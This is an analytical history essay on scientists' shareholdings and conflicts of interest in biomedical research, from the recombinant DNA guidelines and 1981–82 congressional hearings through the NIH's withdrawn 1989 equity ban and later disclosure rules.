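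The practice led to a lawsuit in 1984. *Watch on human experiments* (Budiansky, 1984) reported that Advanced Genetic Sciences, a biotechnology company, wanted to release genetically altered bacteria that might protect crops from frost. The company was already sponsoring a similar experiment by Steven Lindow at the University of California, Berkeley, which Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against genetic engineering, was holding up in court. The company sent the RAC a separate proposal. The RAC announced a closed session, its usual procedure for proprietary information, but several members objected, and it decided to discuss as much as possible in the open.

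Rifkin sued anyway. He argued that the RAC lacked sufficient grounds to close any of the discussion, and that it had failed to give 30 days' notice of the part it now planned to open. A federal appeals court ordered the committee not to discuss the proposal until it had given proper notice and explained why any part of the session should be closed. The judges acted on the technicalities of the complaint and did not rule on whether the RAC could review company proposals in private.

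Rifkin objected to the secrecy, not to members' shares, but secrecy makes a conflict of interest more serious. If a member owned shares in a competitor of the company under review, outsiders could not notice that his questions were unusually hostile. There was also a real argument for closing the session, because the company was not legally required to consult the RAC and might not have done so if its rivals could read the details. A closed review might have been acceptable if the public had known what shares the reviewers owned.

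### Did interests or evidence drive the relaxation?

The historian Susan Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that the controversy over genetic engineering did not end because anyone had resolved the technical problems. It ended because governments, multinational companies, biotechnology firms, scientists and parts of the public exerted their interests. Her longer treatment, the book *Molecular Politics* (1994), stresses that a good deal of scientific uncertainty remained throughout, so no one could simply read the right policy off the evidence. (Wright was a participant as well as a historian. Park and Thacher name her as the professor who first raised objections to a recombinant DNA laboratory at the University of Michigan in 1976. This no more makes her wrong than Biogen made Gilbert wrong.)

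Most of the scientists gave the same explanation as Berg's letter, that new data and years of experience had shown their early fears were exaggerated. Walters, an ethicist, largely agrees, though he thinks the early caution was prudent given what people knew at the time.

If the scientists are right, the record should show that the NIH relaxed the Guidelines after new findings came in, starting with the experiments those findings covered, and that scientists without company ties changed their minds about as readily as those with them. If Wright is right, some relaxation should have come before the evidence supported it and followed the growth of the industry. If shares themselves mattered, scientists should have changed their minds after acquiring them, or favored more relaxation than colleagues who had none.

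The early dates fit the scientists' account fairly well. In January 1978 American and European scientists held a workshop on the risks of putting viral genes into bacteria, and the same year the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published about a hundred pages on the risks of work with *E. coli* K-12. Biologists had also discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain interruptions, called introns, which suggested that bacteria could not use most of those genes in their natural form. The first major relaxation of the rules followed in December 1978. The next, in January 1980, applied to work with K-12, the strain the scientists had studied most.

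But the NIH did not publish its plan for assessing the risks until April 1979, four months after it had first relaxed the Guidelines. Industry also had access to the officials in charge. The records Wright cites include a memorandum on Fredrickson's meeting with private industry on 2 June 1976, just before he issued the first Guidelines, and minutes of meetings between the NIH's parent department and the drug manufacturers' association in October 1978 and May 1979. These records show that companies could put their views to officials while the rules were being set, but not that the companies changed anything.

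A record without accidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If laboratories work for a total of *n* years without an accident, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of an accident is below about 3/*n* per laboratory-year. After 1,000 laboratory-years, that limit is 0.3%, or about one accident in every 330 laboratory-years. This would be reassuring for a minor infection but not for an epidemic. The calculation also holds only if someone would have noticed any harm, and it doesn't cover experiments that the Guidelines had prevented. Supporters of relaxing the rules therefore needed the biological arguments as well, such as that K-12 survives poorly outside the laboratory.

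Wright's comparison with Britain is more persuasive. The British committee included trade unionists who represented laboratory workers, and from 1976 to 1978 its policy differed from the American one. If evidence alone had decided policy, the committee's membership should have made little difference. After 1978, worries about international competition grew and the two countries' policies converged. Walters also notes that several industrial countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, but we would expect this under either explanation, because the countries shared the scientific findings and were competing for the same industry.

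Strict rules benefited Genentech's shareholders for a time, so not all commercial interests favoured looser ones. Genentech, Boyer's company, avoided the strictest requirements by making an artificial insulin gene from chemicals, since the rules mainly covered natural DNA from animals and viruses. Its rivals used natural genes and had to contend with the Guidelines. Genentech announced success in 1978, before the NIH relaxed the Guidelines, and Yi argues that without Asilomar a different team might have succeeded first.

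The same race shows how competition could weaken compliance. In early 1977 a researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified, apparently confusing approval with certification. His colleagues discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the clones into March, and eventually destroyed them. A microbiologist at the university blamed capitalism for souring relations in the laboratory. But scientists were also competing for priority and prestige, and the episode cannot show whether those motives or commercial ones mattered more.

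Some scientists were impatient with safety rules before anyone had founded a company on recombinant DNA. At an earlier meeting at Asilomar, in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale said that even if five or ten people died, this might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research would save. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped to raise the alarm in 1973, was complaining by early 1979 that the Guidelines were not being relaxed quickly enough and that the RAC had become "ponderous". The local safety committees also wanted change in 1981. But the citizens' board in Cambridge, whose members had neither shares nor research at stake, heard 75 hours of testimony and decided that the research should go ahead under stricter conditions than the NIH required. Perhaps the board was stricter because it decided earlier, with less evidence than the RAC had in 1981. People who do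 research for a living may also judge its risks more leniently, whether or not they own shares.

That possibility would support Wright's general thesis, which counts scientists among the interested parties, but it would not show that equity had any effect. The evidence for a separate effect of equity is weak. Berg had become a founding partner of DNAX by the end of 1980, two years after the first major relaxation, but he had already called the hazard mythical in a letter that July. Zaffaroni also approached him in 1980, and it is not certain whether the approach or the letter came first. But Berg also wrote in the letter that he found the bureaucracy "increasingly difficult" to accept, which suggests that his opinion had been forming for some time.

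In 1974 Baltimore was on the committee that called for a halt to certain experiments, and by 1981 he wanted to remove all penalties for breaking the rules. He acquired a commercial tie between those dates, but most of the evidence that recombinant DNA was safe also emerged then, so the timing doesn't show which changed his mind.

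## What did Congress ask in 1981 and 1982, and what did universities do?

In June 1981, the month when the RAC's special panel first met to consider voluntary Guidelines, two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on the commercial use of academic biology. Albert Gore, a Democrat from Tennessee, chaired the Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight, which sat with the Subcommittee on Science, Research and Technology. This hearing was on 8 and 9 June, and the subcommittees held a second on 16 and 17 June 1982. The House Committee on Science and Technology published the transcripts as *Commercialization of academic biomedical research* (1982) and *University/industry cooperation in biotechnology* (1982), respectively.

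The hearings produced no law on faculty equity. A major topic of the first hearing was whether taxpayers were indirectly paying for industry's profits. The leading example was a research contract between a company and a hospital, which had little to do with scientists' shares. Universities wrote their own rules in the same period, but these dealt more with professors' time than with what they owned.

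### The Hoechst contract

On 20 May 1981 the West German chemical and pharmaceutical company Hoechst announced that it would give about $50 million over ten years to Massachusetts General Hospital, a teaching hospital of Harvard Medical School. The money would support a new department of molecular biology, which would have about 50 staff at first and about 100 after it moved into a new building. Its director was Howard Goodman, whose laboratory in San Francisco had used an uncertified plasmid in the race for the insulin gene.

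Massachusetts General Hospital's *Agreement Between MGH and Hoechst A.G* summarises the terms. The $50 million covered only operating costs, and Hoechst would also pay to renovate the department's existing space and to build and equip its part of the new building. In return, Hoechst had a right to a licence under any patent from research it had sponsored "in whole or in part". The two sides would negotiate royalties case by case, based on how much Hoechst had contributed. The company could also send up to four people to work and train in the department.

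The hospital would appoint the staff, and the department would choose its own research. Hoechst could not direct a project. It could decline to fund one, but the department could then look for money elsewhere. Scientists could collaborate with outsiders and publish all their results, as long as they gave the hospital its usual notice. As written, these terms dealt with most of the worries about secrecy and control, but a department that relied on one company for its operating budget would still have had some reason to propose projects the company liked.

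The contract was also large for its time. The table compares it with others that Johnson described in her briefing on commercialisation.

| Company and institution | Date | Total | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoechst, Massachusetts General Hospital | May 1981 | $50 million | 10 | $5.0 million |
| Monsanto, Washington University | June 1982 | $23.5 million | 5 | $4.7 million |
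| Monsanto, Harvard | 1974 | $23 million | 12 | $1.9 million |
| DuPont, Harvard Medical School | June 1981 | $6 million | 5 | $1.2 million |
| Monsanto, Rockefeller University | March 1982 | $4 million | 5 | $0.8 million |

Gore asked whether industry was "skimming off the cream produced by decades of taxpayer funded work". He said that Hoechst had considered how to "leverage public investment at the hospital to its own interest". Hospital spokesman Martin Bander denied that the company would take advantage of public funds to make money, according to The Harvard Crimson's *In Brief* (1981).

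The subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditors, for a legal analysis, which GAO provided in *Comments on Amended Patent Trademark Laws and Contract Analysis* (1981), dated 16 October. By Johnson's account, GAO thought that the hospital should be able to keep research funded by Hoechst separate from research funded by the government. It expected difficulties if it was unclear whether Hoechst alone had paid for the work behind a patent. The words "in part" made such uncertainty possible, because they gave Hoechst a right to a licence even when someone else had paid for most of the research.

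Separate accounts could answer only some of Gore's question, which was about decades of earlier work. A scientist who had trained on federal grants might make a discovery in a laboratory where Hoechst had paid for everything. Hoechst could fairly reply that anyone was free to use the published results of public research, including its competitors, and that it was paying for new work. The royalty terms also helped, since Hoechst would presumably pay more for a patent to which it had contributed less. But the hospital would divide the royalties among the inventor, the department and the laboratory, and the taxpayer would get nothing directly. (The inventor's portion also gave a scientist a stake in the product without any shares.)

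Congress had itself encouraged such deals. The patent law of December 1980 let universities offer companies future licences in exchange for support, even when federal money was involved. The law took effect on 1 July 1981, three weeks after Gore's first hearing.

### What Gore wanted

Gore set out his concerns in December 1982 at a Philadelphia conference on university-industry relations. The Harvard Crimson's *Tackling 'Technology Transfer'* printed excerpts. He said distinguished scientists had told his subcommittee that the new contracts could distort research institutions' priorities and strain scientific openness. He disliked that many of the early contracts were with foreign firms, which might turn American research into foreign profits. He also feared for public trust, since people now had to wonder whether a "breakthrough" was real or meant to boost a stock offering.

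The first concern on his list was Congress's need for "a reasonably neutral source of advice" on recombinant DNA. He said it would be disastrous if the best minds were all on the payrolls of companies with money at stake in the policy debates. This was a better argument than the Solicitor General's remark about Walter Gilbert because it was about the whole supply of experts. If one adviser has a conflict of interest, a government can ask someone else, unless everyone who understands the subject has one too.

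Gore's preferred remedy was more public funding for research, which addressed his other concerns better than it addressed share ownership. A professor who relied less on company contracts might well choose his projects more freely and publish sooner, but a founder who owned 5% of a company would still own 5% if the NIH doubled his grant. Gore also said that the federal government should not be afraid to act when warranted, but in the excerpts he proposed no rule on shares.

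There is little sign that members of Congress connected any of this with advice on hazards. Between the two hearings, the RAC spent months on a proposal by David Baltimore, one of its voting members, who had a commercial tie. Neither Johnson's account of the first hearing nor the published part of Gore's speech mentions the RAC. Johnson discusses the loss of impartial experts, but as a separate objection, and her example comes from the Supreme Court, not the hearing. The two hearing transcripts total 438 pages, so a member of Congress may have raised the subject in passing.

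Other federal bodies also concentrated on research. On the day the first hearing opened, an advisory committee to the NIH director discussed whether industrial support compromised the quality of basic research. *University/Industry Relationships* (1984), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, examined whether the new ties had affected research quality or collaboration among researchers. These questions were reasonable and affected far more scientists than the RAC's decisions did, but a scientist could publish promptly, teach well and choose his own projects, and still give biased advice on safety.

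### The meeting at Pajaro Dunes

By July 1982 Gore's subcommittee had asked the National Academy of Sciences and the Association of American Universities to draft a code of ethics for financial arrangements between universities and industry. In 1983 the association set up a clearinghouse to collect and share universities' policies, which was useful but was not a code.

Some university presidents had already met in March 1982, when Donald Kennedy, the president of Stanford, brought the leaders of Harvard, MIT, the California Institute of Technology and the University of California to Pajaro Dunes, on the California coast. Executives from 11 companies also came, including DuPont, Eli Lilly and Genentech. DuPont was paying for research at Harvard, and Herbert Boyer, a University of California professor, was a vice president of Genentech. The organisers did not invite critics of commercialisation.

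Treibel (1982), a letter to the federal government from a patent officer at the University of Washington, is accompanied by a copy of the meeting's statement and a Washington Post report by Philip Hilts. The statement acknowledged that professors increasingly owned "significant blocks of stock", especially in biotechnology, and that some helped found companies or took executive jobs in them. It said conflicts could arise when a professor combined public funding, private consulting and shares in a company in his own field. It specified no rules and left the remedy to each university.

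It was firmer about universities' own shares, advising them not to invest in a company whose fortunes depended on one of their professors unless they were convinced there were enough safeguards. One reason was the risk of real or apparent favouritism towards the professor, which had also worried Harvard's faculty in 1980.

One provision on patents could have cost a professor money. Under the statement, if he had helped to develop a technology and had a major financial interest in a company that wanted to license it, the university should ordinarily grant a non-exclusive licence, so that the company's competitors could obtain one too. But the statement allowed exceptions for companies with unique skills. A biotechnology company founded by the inventor could often have claimed to have such skills, because the early techniques were hard to learn from anyone else.

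The group could not agree about research contracts that promised a sponsor exclusive rights to every discovery. Some participants thought these rights were a fair return for the sponsor's money, while others wanted the university to judge each invention separately. The statement accepted brief delays in publication while a university filed for a patent. It suggested that universities might publish the relevant terms of their research contracts or have a faculty committee check them, but required neither.

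The statement came close to addressing the problem of advice only once. Its opening pages list five dangers that the participants wanted to avoid, including the danger that agreements with industry might "diminish the role of the university as a credible and impartial resource". The others were harmful secrecy, damage to students' education, interference with the choice of research, and the diversion of professors' energies. The section on what research agreements should protect repeats those four but leaves out impartiality. The omission may have been an accident of drafting, but the four remaining dangers all concerned life inside the university.

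According to Hilts, Kennedy said there had been no vote and anyone who attended could disown any part of the text. Al Meyerhoff, who led a coalition of labour, environmental and consumer groups, called much of it "window dressing". He was surprised that the participants had met for two days without directly addressing conflict-of-interest rules or the public disclosure of researchers' corporate connections. His complaint was fair, since disclosure would have placed little burden on the universities and would have helped outsiders judge a professor's safety advice more than any other measure.

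People at the time compared the Pajaro Dunes meeting with Asilomar. But the NIH had required the laboratories it funded to follow rules based on Asilomar, and no agency imposed rules based on the Pajaro Dunes statement.

### The rules at Harvard and Stanford

Harvard had already acted. In late September 1981 its Faculty Council agreed to recommend a Faculty Committee on Conflicts of Interest, and the full faculty adopted a policy the following month. Under the proposal, as Johnson describes it, professors would have to notify the committee of their outside commitments, which could take up no more than 20% of their time, or one day in a five-day week. She mentions no limit on shares.

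Limiting the time professors spend on outside work is a poor way to control equity, because owning shares takes no time. A professor could hold 10% of a company, work for it every Friday and comply with the rule, but he would still have a financial interest in its success the rest of the week. The policy may have forced Gilbert to choose between Harvard and Biogen, but as Johnson described it, it would not have required him to sell his shares, and leaving Harvard did not stop him from giving opinions on safety.

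The rule did address the fear that professors would neglect their students. A. Bartlett Giamatti, the president of Yale, pressed that concern at the Philadelphia conference. He doubted that a professor could ordinarily meet his obligations to the university while substantially involved in a company. He also thought students might no longer know whether they were working for the university, the professor or the company.

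Stanford already had formal guidelines, written because of its faculty's involvement with the microelectronics industry, and in 1982 it was drafting proposals to tighten them. Its biochemistry department had rejected an arrangement like the one Harvard considered in 1980 and chosen an affiliates programme instead, in which each company paid $12,000 a year for a seminar, a visit from a faculty member and the chance to discuss research. Johnson reports that Stanford's scientists felt this kept them out of direct commercial involvement. The department did stay out, but Paul Berg, one of its professors, was a founding partner of DNAX.

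Universities also found ways to benefit from shares without owning them. Stanford and the University of California at Berkeley arranged with a new company called Engenics for a non-profit research centre to hold 30% of the company's shares and spend any dividends or gains on basic research at the two universities. No professor profited personally from that 30%, but the universities' research budgets would have gained if Engenics did well.

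Every university handled enforcement internally. At Harvard, professors reported to a committee of their colleagues, some of whom might have had companies of their own. One advantage was that colleagues could tell which outside work overlapped with a professor's research. Universities were also tired of federal paperwork. By one estimate, Harvard's faculty spent 80,000 hours on it in 1975. In March 1982 Yale gave up a $30,000 federal grant rather than comply with a rule that scientists account for all their professional time. But a university committee had no particular reason to ask whether a professor's shares might affect his advice to the NIH.

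By early 1985 nearly every university that the Association of American Universities had surveyed had a policy on conflicts of interest, and most of the policies were recent. The association did not try to assess whether they worked. In May 1993 Stanford's faculty senate was discussing another draft of its policy, according to Stanford University News Service's *Senate discusses conflict of interest; hears report on efficiency*. Harvard had traditionally refused shares from start-ups that could not afford licence fees, but a later Harvard committee proposed accepting them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Science Research Conflicts Targeted*.

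### What Congress passed

None of the bills that Johnson listed in July 1982 dealt with shares owned by professors. The closest was a bill from Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, that would have asked the Institute of Medicine to report on how commercialisation was affecting biomedical research.

Congress passed laws that strengthened the ties between universities and companies. In August 1981, two months after the first hearing, it gave companies a 25% tax credit on 65% of what they paid universities for basic research, so a company that spent $1 million could take up to $162,500 off its tax bill. On 23 June 1982, six days after the second hearing ended, the House passed a bill to reserve some federal research money for small businesses. According to the National Academies, the resulting law required agencies with research budgets above $100 million to award 1.25% of their research funds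 to companies that were small and for-profit, as many of the professors' companies were.

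## Why did the attempt to ban equity in 1989 fail?

In September 1989 the NIH proposed barring scientists who worked on research it funded from owning shares in any company the results would affect. The Secretary of Health and Human Services withdrew the proposal before the end of the year, after universities and companies sent hundreds of letters objecting to it. Their best objection was that the ban went far beyond the cases that had prompted it, which mostly involved tests of medical products on patients. A ban limited to such tests would have been workable, but by 1991 White House officials opposed anything stricter than disclosure, even for those tests.

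### From universities to patients

Albert Gore's hearings had mostly focused on what industry might do to universities, but Ted Weiss, a New York Democrat who chaired a different House subcommittee, asked what it might do to patients. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Federal response to misconduct in science: are conflicts of interest hazardous to our health?* (1989) is the transcript of his hearing of 29 September 1988. The committee's report on the subject was *Are Scientific Misconduct and Conflicts of Interest Hazardous to Our Health?* (1990).

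A doctor's financial stake could harm patients in two ways. A doctor with shares in the maker of an experimental drug might give it to people who should not have it, or tell them too little about it. He might also exaggerate his results, which could lead other doctors to prescribe a drug that did not work. People could disagree about how commercial a university should be, but nobody favoured either of these harms.

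The hearings also linked conflicts of interest with fraud. David Korn, dean of Stanford's medical school at the time, recalled in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Medicine* (2011) that a decade of congressional hearings had convinced journalists and leading members of Congress of this link. By his account, only a few of the scientists caught in misconduct had substantial financial conflicts. Korn came from the institutions under attack, but his point is fair, because a few notorious cases can show that money sometimes accompanies bad research but not how often it does.

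### The eye ointment

Scheffer Tseng, a research fellow at the Harvard-affiliated Massachusetts Eye and Ear Infirmary, was testing a vitamin A ointment for dry eyes while he owned shares in its maker, Spectra Pharmaceutical Services. The Harvard Crimson's *Interesting Conflicts* (1988), an editorial that drew on reports in the Boston Globe, put his stake at $3.4 million. His supervisor, Kenneth Kenyon, held another $340,000. The Globe alleged that Tseng had illegally given the ointment to almost 300 patients, had not properly informed them about it, and had written misleading reports that exaggerated its benefits.

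Tseng and his family made more than $1 million from the shares, according to Globe reporting cited in The Harvard Crimson's *Eye Researcher Takes Leave* (1988). Kenyon gave up his profits after the medical school concluded that they were a conflict of interest. The dean said the research had lacked "sufficient safeguards to protect against potential bias". Weeks earlier, the school had announced its venture fund and assured the university that it could keep professors' financial interests from influencing their research.

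In *Open-label Crossover Study of Vitamin A Ointment*, Gilbard, Huang and colleagues tested the treatment on 11 patients and found it no better than a placebo at increasing tears. A trial this small could easily miss a modest benefit, but it did not support large claims.

*Corrupting Science* (1989), an article in Multinational Monitor, a magazine that campaigned against corporate abuses, called Tseng's data fraudulent. Murray's *State Clears Prof of Ethics Charges* reported that state authorities brought charges against both doctors in May 1990 and that the medical board dismissed all the charges in March 1992. The case therefore illustrates why internal supervision can fail, since the supervisor owned shares in the same company, but it is a poor example of proven fraud.

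### The clot-dissolving drug

The other well-known case involved Genentech, Herbert Boyer's company. It made t-PA, a genetically engineered protein that dissolves blood clots, for doctors to give shortly after a heart attack. The NIH sponsored trials of the drug, and Weiss's subcommittee alleged that two members of the executive committee overseeing them had Genentech shares and options, according to *Activase and Streptokinase Simultaneous Approvals by FDA*, a report in the drug-industry newsletter Pink Sheet.

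Genentech hoped to show that dissolving clots would save lives. In May 1987 an advisory panel to the Food and Drug Administration agreed that the company's drug t-PA dissolved clots, but said the company's studies did not show that it prolonged life or protected the heart (Bennett, *Genentech's TPA Faced Tougher Test Before FDA*). The same day, the panel recommended approving streptokinase, a rival drug made from a bacterial enzyme. The agency approved both drugs that November, within a week of each other.

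Victor Marder, a blood specialist at the University of Rochester, had served on the board that monitored data from the early trials. He told Weiss that the timing made him suspect the agency had delayed one drug and hurried the other, though he thought both deserved approval. When a Republican member asked about conflicts of interest, Marder replied that "even if someone were biased the data could not be changed".

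This is a good answer to any suggestion that the shareholders had falsified results, but it does not cover the decisions a committee makes before and after collecting data, such as whether to measure clots or deaths and how to describe the findings. The allegation was not proof that the shares had influenced any of these decisions. Marder himself thought regulators could take advice from people "entirely unassociated with the study".

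Later trials showed that t-PA had a small advantage at best. Bain's *Takeover Is Rx For tPA Blues At Genentech* reports that a large Italian study in 1990 found it no more effective than streptokinase, which cost a tenth as much. The Los Angeles Times article *Genentech Stock Falls After Journal Questions Drug's Value* reports that a major trial in 1993 found t-PA superior, but that a leading medical journal judged it only slightly more effective. The investigators who owned shares may well have been right that the drug worked, but a hospital deciding whether to pay ten times as much for it still had reason to want the opinion of someone without shares.

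George Galasso, an NIH official, later said that a version of this argument had led to the 1989 proposal. He told BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, that an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* had praised a new drug and disclosed in a footnote that 60% of its authors held shares in the company. He would not name the drug, but BioWorld learned elsewhere that it was t-PA. Galasso thought the authors had been right to declare their shares. But he worried that, even if the research was sound, a doctor in Iowa would read the footnote and wait for someone else to test the drug, so taxpayers would have paid for evidence nobody trusted.

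One case Weiss raised concerned research grants and honoraria rather than shares, so a ban on equity would not have covered it. Pink Sheet's *Retin-A Researcher Funding From Ortho Questioned by Rep. Weiss (D-NY)* describes his complaint about John Voorhees, an author of a 1988 article on using the skin cream Retin-A against sun damage. Voorhees had received $253,120 in research grants from the company Ortho in the year before publication and $689,750 in the year after. Weiss also alleged that he took 13 honoraria in 1988.

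### What the NIH proposed

James Wyngaarden, then director of the NIH, promised Weiss's subcommittee in June 1989 that the agency would write guidelines. The NIH already required its own scientists to show that they had no financial association with any company whose products they studied. It had no similar rule for the outside researchers who received about $7 billion a year in grants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NIH to Draft Researchers' Code of Ethics*. Their universities had to have written conflict-of-interest policies but could largely decide what to put in them.

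After a public meeting later that month, the agency published a draft on 15 September, jointly with the federal agency for research on alcohol, drug abuse and mental health. The NIH's *Request for Comment on Proposed Guidelines for Policies on Conflict of Interest* (1989) applied to investigators, key employees, consultants and anyone else with a critical influence on the funded research, and to their spouses and dependants. Its main provisions were as follows.

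| Subject | Requirement | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report all financial interests and outside professional activities to the institution when applying for a grant, and update the report every year | None; the institution would normally keep the reports confidential |
| Equity | Own no shares or options in a company that the outcome of the research would affect, or whose product the project evaluates | Common laboratory equipment; blind trusts; diversified mutual funds; other holdings outside the investor's control; waivers for insignificant holdings |
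| Sharing results | Give no information or research products to a company with which a conflict exists until they are public | None |
| Fees and management posts | Accept none from a company whose product the project tests | Other companies' fees, if disclosed, provided they do not endanger objectivity or bring special access to information |

The institution could grant waivers but had to report them to the NIH. It could also appoint a panel of at least three people, one of them from outside, to review the disclosures. The NIH could allow a conflict if it decided that doing so best served the public and the agency. The draft exempted research under the small-business programme Congress created in 1982, so a company could receive a federal grant for work by scientists who owned it.

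Universities could not safely have ignored the guidelines, although Mervis, in *NIH Ethics Guidelines Draw Hostile Response*, called them voluntary, and Multinational Monitor found it ironic that universities were so angry about something they could ignore. A university had to certify on every application that it had, or would soon have, policies in accord with the draft. The equity ban was one of the "basic standards for all institutions", and a university that did not comply could eventually lose funding.

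### The reaction

Comments were due by 15 December. The NIH's spokeswoman said it received more than 600, and later accounts put the number above 700. Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT and several University of California campuses opposed the draft. So did professional societies, hospitals, dozens of small biotechnology companies and some large drug companies, including Pfizer. Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, criticised the draft on behalf of a state biotechnology centre.

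Much of the criticism was abuse. A vice president of MIT called the guidelines "flawed beyond redemption", and an engineering dean in Texas accused the NIH of "promulgating nonsense". An executive at a chemical company said the guidelines would hand biotechnology to the Japanese. More substantially, critics argued that professors needed a financial interest as an incentive to turn discoveries into products. Frederick Fluegel, a venture investor, supported this by comparing innovation in capitalist and communist countries, but that comparison is little help in deciding whether a doctor should own shares in the company whose drug he is testing.

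The drug makers' association said the NIH's draft rules "would be devastating to companies with strong ties to the academic research community" and objected that the equity ban was too severe, Pink Sheet reported. The Industrial Biotechnology Association wanted the NIH to turn the draft into voluntary "points to consider" and to set a dollar threshold for honoraria.

The most serious warning came from within the NIH. A committee of its AIDS trials network wrote on 5 December that the network might collapse if investigators withdrew and drug companies stopped taking part. Anthony Fauci, who directed the institute responsible, agreed and called the guidelines a "potential disaster". The prospect was frightening in 1989, and the people warning of it wanted the research done and were not defending a company's profits.

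Louis Sullivan, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, withdrew the guidelines on 29 December, two weeks after the deadline. *Conflict Rules for Scientists Are Scrapped* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reports that he said there was a "crucial need" to protect against abuses, but he did not want to impose burdens that might be "unnecessary or counterproductive" or endanger American leadership in the field. He asked the NIH for new options and said any changes would go through formal rulemaking, with a published proposal and a chance to comment.

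Some people thought the NIH had wanted the attempt to fail. Leonard Minsky, who led a group that favoured strict rules, believed the agency had written an unacceptable draft so that it could use the protests as a reason to drop the subject. An aide to Weiss said the theory was "not inconsistent" with how the NIH had behaved, and complained that its June meeting had featured administrators instead of researchers. Katherine Bick, the official in charge of the draft, replied that the agency was "not so Machiavellian". Minsky's evidence was mostly other people's suspicions, and the NIH's later conduct counts against his theory, since by early 1991 it had written new guidelines that went further than the White House wanted.

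### Was the ban too broad?

Wyngaarden thought so. He had left the NIH six weeks before it published the draft and had expected guidelines for university scientists who were carrying out clinical trials. "I was astounded," he told Mervis, in *NIH Rebuffed, Rethinks New Ethics Regulations*. (His surprise is a little odd. In June he had told Weiss that the NIH's meeting would consider whether scientists should profit from information obtained in their research, a question that applies well beyond trials.)

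The problem was the phrase "affected by the outcome of the research". Suppose a geneticist had an NIH grant to study how yeast cells release proteins, and owned shares in a company that made proteins in yeast. He had no patients and no product to test, and other laboratories could repeat his experiments. The draft would still have barred him from holding the shares, because a useful discovery might help the company. It can also be hard to predict which companies the results of basic research will affect.

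Janet Newburgh, an NIH official, said the agency had meant a narrower ban, under which researchers could not own shares in companies whose products they were testing but could usually own shares in companies that sponsored their work. That rule was sensible, but the draft was broader. It had a separate phrase for companies whose products a project evaluated, so if the ban covered only those companies, the draft's words about the outcome of the research would have been redundant. A university lawyer could hardly have relied on Newburgh's interpretation when certifying that the university complied.

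The waivers did not solve the problem either. They were for holdings too small to influence the research, but the draft set no threshold. Each university would have had to decide for itself which holdings qualified and report its decisions to the agency that funded much of its research.

### Would founders have left research?

Some founders would probably have given up NIH grants to keep their shares. At the price Schering-Plough paid for DNAX, a 5% stake in such a company would have been worth $1.4 million. A founder who sold his stake in the company's first year to keep a grant would probably have received far less, if he could find a buyer at all. Young companies also offer shares because they have little cash. Wolfe (1993), in *Statement of Sidney M. Wolfe, M.D*, recalled a contact-lens maker that gave stock or options to the doctors testing its lens around 1972 because it was too poor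 to pay them. Wolfe was complaining about the practice, but his example also shows why a ban threatened small companies more than Pfizer.

Still, the draft left founders several ways to continue. A founder could put his shares in a blind trust, or do the research at his company with a small-business grant. The list of prohibited interests did not mention patent royalties, so a professor could still have profited from a product he had invented. These exceptions weaken the claim that the ban would have removed professors' reasons to work with industry. They would also have made the ban less effective, since a founder with a blind trust or royalties could still have had a stake in the result.

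The ban also would not have affected most scientists. In the 1995 survey of life scientists, only about 8% reported a start-up company. The objectors could reply that these were often the leading researchers. This is a reasonable concern about a rule covering all NIH research, but it is less persuasive for clinical trials. A founder may be the only person who can develop a technique in the laboratory, but once there is a drug to test, another doctor can usually run the trial.

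### Was a narrower ban available?

Some researchers banned equity themselves. *Confronting the Issues of Patient Safety and Investigator Conflict of Interest* (Topol, Armstrong and colleagues, 1992) described the rules of GUSTO, a large international trial that compared t-PA with streptokinase. The principal investigator at each site had to confirm in writing that he had no equity in any of the sponsors, which included Genentech, the maker of t-PA. The committees that ran the trial and monitored its safety adopted the safeguards too. GUSTO found t-PA superior in 1993, so the best evidence for Genentech's drug came from investigators who had given such assurances. The NIH's rule for its own scientists was another precedent for a ban.

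Even a narrow ban could exclude some of the best researchers from a trial. Richard Rose, a vice president of the biotechnology company Cytel, told BioWorld that Cytel had gone without one of the best outside researchers for a melanoma trial because the researcher was a director of the company and a consultant to it. Rose thought this was right, partly because investors would not believe results from a biased investigator. Craig Venter, a major shareholder in Human Genome Sciences, agreed that it would be "a real conflict" for him to test that company's drugs with an NIH grant.

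Confining the ban to trials would not have satisfied everyone. The AIDS network ran clinical trials, so Wyngaarden's version would have covered its investigators. If the part of the draft that alarmed them was the ban on fees or the limits on sharing results with companies, the NIH could have changed that part and kept the ban on shares.

A ban covering only clinical trials would also have done nothing about advice on the hazards of recombinant DNA. Neither this version nor the September draft mentioned members of the RAC as such. But under the September draft, a molecular biologist on the committee might have had to sell his biotechnology shares if he had an NIH grant. Under the narrower ban, he could have kept the shares, the grant and his seat.

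The NIH circulated a second draft in 1990. According to Pink Sheet, it combined disclosure with action "where necessary" to eliminate or prevent inappropriate interests. By March 1991 the agency had finished new guidelines and was waiting for permission to publish them. But a working group of the President's Council on Competitiveness had just reported that there was no reason to go beyond disclosure. Mervis (1991), in *NIH Guidelines Could Face a Veto From White House*, wrote that the administration was unlikely to accept anything stricter, even for clinical scientists with holdings in the companies whose products they were evaluating. The rule the government adopted in 1995 did not ban equity.

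## What disclosure rules followed, and did they work?

After the ban on equity failed, researchers with federal grants could usually keep their shares as long as they reported them. From 1995 they reported them to their own universities, which decided how to handle any conflicts, while a growing number of journals asked authors to disclose their interests to readers. Federal auditors later found that universities seldom made researchers reduce or give up their interests, and that the NIH knew very little about the conflicts among its grant holders. The government tightened the rule in 2011. It is hard to say whether these rules made research less biased, because the auditors examined how institutions handled conflicts, not whether the science was sound.

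### The journals

In 1984, according to Krimsky in *Science on Trial*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* became the first leading medical journal to require authors of original research to disclose their financial ties to companies. It later barred authors with conflicts of interest from writing reviews and commentaries. There is good reason for the stricter rule, because other scientists can check the methods and data in a research article, while a review depends more on its author's judgement of which studies to believe and so is closer to advice.

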